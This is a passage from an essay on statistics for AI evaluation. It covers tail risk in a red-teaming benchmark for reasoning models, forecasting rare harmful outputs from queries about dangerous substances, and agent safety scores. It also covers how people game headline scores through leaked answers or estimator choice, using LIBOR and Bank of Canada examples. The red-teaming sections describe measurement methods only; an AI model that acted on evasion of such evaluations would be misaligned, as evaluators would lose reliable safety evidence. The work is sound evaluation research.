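*Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used several tail measures to check whether its averages hid serious weaknesses. Its benchmark, RT-LRM, has 30 tasks that test truthfulness, safety and efficiency. The paper compared reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, with the models they were built from or closely related ones. The table shows the difference under each summary, with negative numbers where the reasoning models did worse.

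| Summary of the tasks | Truthfulness | Safety | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −3.8 | −2.9 | −4.5 |
| Median | −3.1 | −2.1 | −3.9 |
| 10th percentile | −6.4 | −7.0 | −10.2 |
| Worst five tasks | −6.0 | −6.5 | −10.1 |
| Worst three tasks | −7.1 | −8.2 | −12.4 |
| Worst task | −9.6 | −11.3 | −18.7 |
| Three critical tasks chosen in advance | −5.7 | −6.1 | −9.5 |

The reasoning models do worse under every summary, but how much worse depends on the summary used. The safety gap on the worst task is more than five times the gap on the median task. These figures are best compared with one another, not read as percentage points, because the paper's main results imply an average safety gap of 4.9 points across its 12 pairs of models.

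The worst-task figure is probably the least reliable in the table. The smallest safety task has 34 requests, so one request moves its score by 2.9 points. Choosing the worst task after seeing the results also tends to select tasks on which a model was unlucky. The critical tasks avoid this problem because experts picked them for their importance before seeing any scores. Their safety gap of −6.1 is therefore the best evidence that the mean understates the difference on the tasks that matter most.

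### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

The rule of three gives an upper bound when a test finds no failures, but no estimate of the rate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to get an estimate from near misses. A query that produces no bad answer may still have had a 1% chance of producing one. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, p, and forecast how high it will get among many more queries:

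1. Estimate p for each query in a small test set.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates ψ to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least that high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the highest p among n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. The upper ends of many distributions approach one of three standard shapes. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the relationship in step 3 is approximately linear. Suppose the top query in a hundred has a p of 0.01% and the top query in a thousand has a p of 0.1%. Extending the line through these points gives about 0.6% for the top query in 10,000 and 2% for the top query in 100,000.

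Jones and colleagues tested this on queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries per substance, fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of them, and forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000.

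The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. However, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, measured on a logarithmic scale. Most of the tests used the probability of one specific sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but is lower than the probability of getting a harmful answer of any kind.

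The forecast highest p is not the whole risk. If each query gets one answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each of 10,000 queries has a p of 0.01%, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, although no single query looks dangerous. Both calculations assume that real queries resemble the test queries, but adversaries have a strong incentive to send queries that don't.

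Ten data points also give little basis for extrapolation. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) examined whether the shape of the tail distinguishes models beyond their mean and the size of their extremes. The shape did not distinguish them in a test of toxic language with four open models, but the analysis failed its preset checks before reaching the comparison of shapes. The result is therefore better evidence that the shape was hard to estimate than that the models' tails were alike. An evaluator can use such forecasts to decide where to test more, but they are weak grounds for declaring a system safe.

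### Reliability scores for agents

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. They scored the consistency of outcomes as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Four successes in five runs give 0.36, while five successes or five failures give 1, so a high score means that an agent is predictable but not necessarily good.

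Consistency was low across all the models, and overall reliability improved only slightly over two years, while accuracy rose a lot. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) cites a similar result from another benchmark, where neither larger models nor more complex designs guaranteed greater reliability under stress.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. They report it separately as

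safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of violations

with severities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high. This prevents a good consistency score from offsetting a safety problem, but the safety score is still an average. Their hypothetical agent would get 0.99.

The severity scale also compresses the differences between minor and severe harms. If the minor harms in the 1,000-scenario example count as 0.25 and the severe ones as 1, the agent scores 0.989, and the minor harms account for 56% of the loss. On the original scale, where a minor harm counts as 1 and a severe one as 100, the minor harms account for 5% of the harm. An evaluator who used the compressed scale might spend more effort on misdirected messages than on wiped databases.

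A limit on severe failures avoids this trade-off. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* describes CCPO, a method that looks for the cheapest way to run an agent while requiring a minimum reliability and capping the rate of catastrophic failures. CCPO can reject a set-up whose worst failures are too severe, even if it meets every ordinary performance target.

Another option is to plot the whole tail. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) scores the risk of each step an agent takes and plots a curve of the risk level that a given share of steps exceeds. With four language models, its method for constraining agents had much lower risk at the extreme end than the alternatives. The same risk scorer produced all the curves, so a dangerous action it failed to recognise would not show up in any of them.

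### When the worst result is a mistake

Suppose the agent had caused only the 25 minor harms, but a grading error gave one harmless run a harm of 100:

| Measure | Correct grading | One run wrongly scored 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% trimmed mean | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Average of the worst five | 1 | 20.8 |
| Greatest harm | 1 | 100 |

No formula can distinguish a single real catastrophe from a false one, because the two look the same in the data. A measure that reacts to one will react just as strongly to the other, and the trimmed mean is unaffected by the false one only because it would also be unaffected by the real one. Robustness to false catastrophes has to come from checking the scenarios and the grading.

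Benchmark errors are common enough to matter. Chen and colleagues checked the labels in RT-LRM and found that 93.7% were accurate, so about one in 16 was wrong. In τ-bench, which tests agents on customer service requests, an earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26 for their main results and then compared the two sets. On the clean tasks, accuracy was significantly higher and safety scores improved for almost every agent. Consistency did not reliably improve, so the faulty tasks do not explain why the agents' results varied from run to run.

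## Choosing and reporting a headline score

People can distort a headline score in two ways. They can inflate some of the results that go into it, or they can choose the estimator that suits them after seeing the results. Trimming limits some of the damage from inflated results, but it also gives evaluators more estimators to choose from.

### What one inflated score can do

Suppose a system scores 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62 on five tasks, and its developer then trains it on leaked answers to the first task, raising that score to 100. The mean rises from 60 to 68.4, but the median and the 20% trimmed mean rise only to 61. A single false score can move the median only as far as the neighbouring score, which is usually very close on a benchmark with many tasks.

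Voting theory provides a stronger argument for the median. In *On Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness* (1980), the economist Hervé Moulin considered voters who each have a favourite point on a line and like outcomes less the further they are from it on either side. If an odd number of voters each name a point and the median wins, nobody can gain by lying. A voter whose favourite is above the median changes nothing by naming a higher point, and can only push the result further away by naming one below the median.

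Moulin also proved a converse. If a rule uses only the voters' stated favourites, treats all voters alike and never rewards a lie, it must be the median of the votes and some fixed extra votes. A trimmed mean that averages several votes is not such a median, so it can reward a lie. Suppose five judges favour marks of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the rule drops the highest and lowest, giving a result of 6. If the judge who favours 7 says 10 instead, the trimmed mean rises to 6.33, which that judge prefers, while the median stays at 6.

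The theorem is about preferences, though, and a benchmark score is supposed to be a measurement. A developer usually wants the highest possible score rather than an accurate one. The median limits how much a developer can gain from one false score, but it gives them no reason to report honestly.

### LIBOR

LIBOR, for decades the main reference interest rate for loans and derivatives, shows that people can manipulate a trimmed mean. Each bank on a panel of large banks estimated the rate it would pay to borrow from other banks. With 16 banks, the calculation dropped the four highest and four lowest estimates and averaged the other eight, so LIBOR was an interquartile mean (IQM). Rupert cites it as an example of trimming to reduce the effect of outliers and manipulation.

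Suppose the 16 honest submissions are 3.00%, 3.01% and so on up to 3.15%.

| What the banks submit | Mean of all 16 | Mean of the middle eight |
|---|---|---|
| Honest estimates | 3.075% | 3.075% |
| The bank at 3.04% submits 9% | 3.448% | 3.085% |
| The bank at 3.04% submits 3.12% | 3.080% | 3.085% |
| The banks at 3.04% to 3.07% all submit 3.15% | 3.099% | 3.115% |
| Every bank submits 0.05 points too little | 3.025% | 3.025% |

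Trimming works very well against the absurd submission of 9%, but a submission of 3.12%, which nobody would notice, moves the trimmed mean just as far. The 3.12% submission moves the trimmed mean twice as far as it would move the ordinary mean, because each of the eight remaining submissions has twice the weight. Four banks acting together can move the rate by 0.04 percentage points without leaving the range of honest estimates. On a $10 billion contract that pays three months' interest, even 0.01 percentage points is worth $250,000.

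Real banks used these methods. In June 2012 Barclays agreed to pay British and American authorities about £290 million. Its traders had asked colleagues to adjust the bank's rate submissions to benefit their trades, and had sometimes sought help from other banks. During the financial crisis, Barclays had also submitted rates that were too low, to avoid looking weak. Other banks had the same incentive, and trimming can't remove an error that most of the panel shares.

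A developer might train a system on practice questions that closely resemble the whole test. If this adds 3 points to the score on every task, the mean, the median and every trimmed mean rise by 3 points. Trimming is therefore a weak defence against training for the test, and evaluators need other protections, such as secret test items.

### The incentive to neglect the worst tasks

Trimming also changes which genuine improvements a developer has reason to make. Suppose a system scores 5 on the worst of ten tasks and 40 on the next worst. With the same budget, its developer can raise the worst score to 35 or a middling score from 70 to 72.

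| Improvement | Gain in the mean | Gain in the 10% trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| Worst task from 5 to 35 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Middling task from 70 to 72 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

The larger improvement doesn't raise the trimmed mean, because the task is still the worst of the ten. Work on that task raises the trimmed mean only once the task's score passes 40. The developer could even let that score fall to 0 in exchange for a small gain on other tasks. This incentive can last for years if the same tasks stay at the bottom, as Lim and colleagues found for several Atari games.

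### Choosing after seeing the results

An evaluator who has seen the results can calculate a mean, a median and five trimmed means, and publish the one that puts a favoured system first. Researchers have similar freedom when they choose tasks and decide how much to tune each method.

Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, measured how much such choices can matter for algorithms that learn from recorded behaviour instead of by trial and error. They trained 162,864 policies (rules for choosing actions) with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, half for continuous control, such as moving a simulated robot, and half for Atari games.

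The choice of tasks had a large effect on which algorithm came first. The algorithm ACT came first on the full set of 57 continuous-control datasets. Omi and colleagues then drew 2,000 random subsets at each of four sizes and counted how often another algorithm came first by both the IQM and the optimality gap (the average shortfall from a target score). This happened in 25% of subsets with 10 datasets, 24% with 12, 21% with 15 and 15% with 20.

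One earlier paper used 12 datasets for its continuous-control comparison. A researcher who drew five random subsets of that size would have about a 74% chance of finding at least one with a different winner. Omi and colleagues searched their random subsets and found sets of 10 to 12 datasets that clearly favoured ACT, DT or BCQ, so a researcher could have made a plausible-looking case for any of the three.

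Random subsets become more reliable as they grow, but a large set can still be unbalanced. Of the 57 datasets, 32 came from agents trained by reinforcement learning and the rest from people, scripts and other sources, so a pooled score mostly reflects the reinforcement learning group. IQM rankings from two different kinds of source agreed on the order of a pair of algorithms only about 59% of the time on average, compared with about 63% for random groups of the same sizes.

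Tuning also reversed the order of BCQ and IQL on 49 datasets. BCQ was ahead with settings based on the original papers, but IQL was ahead after Omi and colleagues tuned both. In 92% of the 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset they examined, changing an algorithm's settings caused more variation than changing the random seed. Extra runs of a badly tuned rival therefore make the estimate of its score more precise, but don't show how well it would do if properly tuned.

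In a test of six algorithms on 25 environments, the IQM was 0.47 with a software library's default settings and 0.93 with full tuning. A researcher who tunes a new method thoroughly but runs its rivals with default settings could create a gap of this size even if the methods were equally good. Most of the gain came within 25 to 50 tuning trials, but the continuous-control rankings took longer to settle.

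There is much less evidence on metrics. The IQM and the optimality gap gave the same overall winner in both halves of the study, but on MuJoCo, a group of simulated-movement tasks, IQL had the best IQM and ACT had the best optimality gap. Omi and colleagues did not compare the mean with the median, so their study can't show how often that choice would change a winner. It does show that fixing the estimator in advance is not enough if a researcher can still choose the tasks and the tuning budget afterwards.

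### Canada's core inflation measures

The Bank of Canada has had a public dispute over this kind of choice. It targets total consumer price inflation of 2% but judges the underlying trend by core inflation, for which it adopted three "preferred" measures in 2016. CPI-trim drops 20% of the weight from each end of the monthly price changes, CPI-median is the weighted median of those changes, and CPI-common comes from a statistical model of price changes shared across categories. The bank stopped preferring CPI-common in 2022 because new data kept causing large revisions to its past values.

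In August 2025, the remaining two preferred measures were around 3%, while total inflation was 1.9% and other core measures were around 2.5%, according to a speech by deputy governor Rhys Mendes for the Bank of Canada (2025). The bank judged that the underlying rate was about 2.5%. Mendes noted that a difference of half a percentage point can decide whether the bank cuts interest rates or leaves them unchanged.

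He also described a weakness of CPI-trim. When the bank raises interest rates, mortgage interest costs rise and stay high for years as homeowners renew their loans. CPI-trim correctly dropped this large component every month, but doing so used up part of the 20% it could drop from the top, so it could drop fewer of the other temporary increases. In December 2024 CPI-trim was 2.5%, while a version that removed mortgage interest before trimming was 2.1%. A benchmark can have the same problem. If a system always fails two tasks out of twenty, a 10% trim drops those two every time and leaves in any other task that scores low because of a bug.

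Economists at the National Bank of Canada, a commercial bank, had suspected a different motive and criticized the central bank for seeming to cite core measures selectively to support its decisions (Arseneau and Ducharme, 2026, *Hot Charts*). They were happier with the central bank's January 2026 report, which used only the two preferred measures. The two it left out had similar average rates, so the choice did not look like cherry-picking.

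The central bank had statistical reasons to doubt its measures, and no evidence here proves that it chose them to justify a decision. But outsiders could not easily tell whether it had changed emphasis for those reasons or for convenience, because it had not said in advance when it would set a preferred measure aside. Kronick, Ambler and Koeppl (2026) report in *The Bank of Canada’s Communication Conundrum* that the bank had repeatedly used different combinations of measures since 2021.

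Kronick and colleagues also found that no measure reliably predicted inflation better than the others. From 1993 to 2025, each of the four measures they compared with total inflation differed from it by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. But the gap in a single month can be large in either direction, which leaves plenty of room to choose a convenient number. The preferred measures were about one point above total inflation in August 2025, partly because the government had removed a carbon tax. By October 2026 they were more than one point below it, with total inflation at 3.09%, CPI-trim at 1.84% and CPI-median at 2.04% (Cloud Y, 2026, *Canada CPI Oct 2026*).

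In November 2026, Bank of Canada governor Tiff Macklem admitted that the bank's messages had been confusing. BNN Bloomberg's *Macklem admits Bank of Canada offered mixed messaging on core inflation in past* (2026) quotes him as saying that financial market participants sometimes felt "we were moving the inflation goalposts". The bank now plans to focus on CPIX, which it used from 2001 to 2016, according to Baystreet.ca's *Bank Of Canada Maintains 2% Inflation Target*. CPIX always leaves out the same eight groups of items, including gasoline and mortgage interest.

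This weakens Rupert's argument that trimming, unlike a fixed exclusion, requires no judgement about which prices are noisy. That advantage disappears when an institution uses its judgement to switch between several such measures. The bank also has an *Inflation dashboard* (2026) with a range of indicators, which makes selective quotation easier to detect but provides more numbers to quote.

### Separate numbers for separate jobs

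Cecchetti and Schoenholtz argue in Money and Banking that a central bank needs two kinds of number, and that using one for both purposes creates trouble. The public needs one to hold the bank to account, and it should be simple, broad, familiar, published quickly and rarely revised. Policymakers need another to estimate the trend, and for this they can use trimmed means and change the method as they learn more.

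They cite Canada as having explained this division clearly, since its central bank called the core measures an operational guide and total inflation the target. Macklem's admission three months later suggests that explaining the division once isn't enough. Mendes had already said the word "preferred" may have led markets to give these measures too much weight. Kronick and colleagues want the bank to keep using core measures internally but explain its decisions through forecasts of total inflation.

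For benchmarks, the public number should usually be a mean over every task, with published weights. If scores have no ceiling, the evaluator can cap or rescale them first. A developer can use an interquartile mean internally to choose between two training methods, and can change the trim whenever it finds a better one. The case for separating the public and internal numbers is stronger here than for inflation, because a developer decides which tasks to work on, while a central bank doesn't set the price of gasoline. The published number therefore directly affects which tasks the developer neglects.

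Anyone who sets a target should choose the number and the estimator together. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz point out that a 2% inflation target is stricter with one price index than with another, because the indices overstate the rise in the cost of living by different amounts. The effect can be much larger on a benchmark. If a company requires a score of 80% on a right-or-wrong test before it buys a system, and the seller reports the IQM, a system with 65% accuracy meets the requirement.

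### A reporting procedure

An evaluator can prevent most of these problems by following seven steps:

1. **Name the estimand.** Decide whether the score should estimate the mean over all tasks, performance on a typical task, or the rate of some failure. Say who will use it and for what.
2. **Inspect the distribution.** Plot results from earlier systems or a pilot test. Look for skew, scores without a ceiling and clusters at 0 or 1, and find out what caused the outliers.
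3. **Fix the trim fraction in advance.** Publish it before testing the new system, along with the tasks, the weights and the tuning budget for each method. State whether the percentage applies to each end, and whether trimming comes before or after averaging the runs.
4. **Publish the mean, the trimmed estimate and their gap.** If two systems change places between the estimates, say so next to the ranking.
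5. **List the trimmed results.** Give each dropped task or run with its score, separately for each system.
6. **Report the tail separately.** Use a measure that suits the stated purpose, such as a failure count or the average of the worst 5%.
7. **Recheck the trim when tasks or systems change.** If the rule needs to change, rescore the old systems and publish both versions for a while.

A rule fixed in advance can turn out to be bad, as the Dallas Fed's did after goods prices stopped falling. Step 7 allows for this, and publishing the score under both the old and new rules lets readers see how much of a change comes from the new rule.

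### Three examples

Suppose a system answers 340 of 400 right-or-wrong quiz questions correctly, and the evaluator wants to estimate its accuracy on questions of this kind. Trimming doesn't help with right-or-wrong items, so the evaluator sets the trim fraction to zero and reports 85%, with a 95% interval of about 3.5 points either way.

An evaluator who doesn't trim has no trimmed score or gap to report, but some questions may still be faulty. Suppose an audit finds six wrong answer keys, and the system had received credit for two of those questions. Without the six questions, its accuracy is 338 out of 394, or 85.8%. The evaluator publishes the original and corrected accuracies, lists the six questions, and rescores every other system in the same way. A breakdown by subject shows where the 56 remaining errors occurred.

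**Game scores without a ceiling.** A researcher trains an agent five times on each of 20 games and wants to compare its training method with another on a typical game. Human-normalised scores from earlier agents have a few huge values, so the researcher chooses the IQM of all 100 runs in advance. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose every run on a game gets the same score:

| Number of games | Score on each |
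|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 14 |

The mean is 4.03 and the interquartile mean (IQM) is 1.00, a gap of 3.03. The list of trimmed runs contains every run on the five best and five worst games, so readers can see the scores of 0.1 that the IQM leaves out.

A capped mean of 0.73 would be a better headline for a claim about the whole collection. With real runs, the researcher would give the other method the same tuning budget and add bootstrap intervals, because results vary between runs. If the next generation of agents beats the human on nearly every game, the researcher should reconsider both the cap and the trim.

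Suppose an evaluator runs an agent once in each of 2,000 scenarios to estimate how often it causes severe harm. Most harm scores will be 0, and trimming would discard the few high scores the test is meant to find, so the evaluator sets the trim fraction across scenarios to zero. Before the test, the evaluator defines severe harm and states how many cases would count against releasing the agent.

Suppose the agent causes severe harm four times. The headline is "4 in 2,000", or 0.2%, with a 95% upper bound of about 0.46% if the scenarios are independent. The evaluator describes all four cases, reports minor harms separately and explains how the scenarios differ from ordinary use.

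If several judges rate the severity of each transcript, the evaluator can still use their median rating, as long as someone reads every transcript that any judge rated severe.
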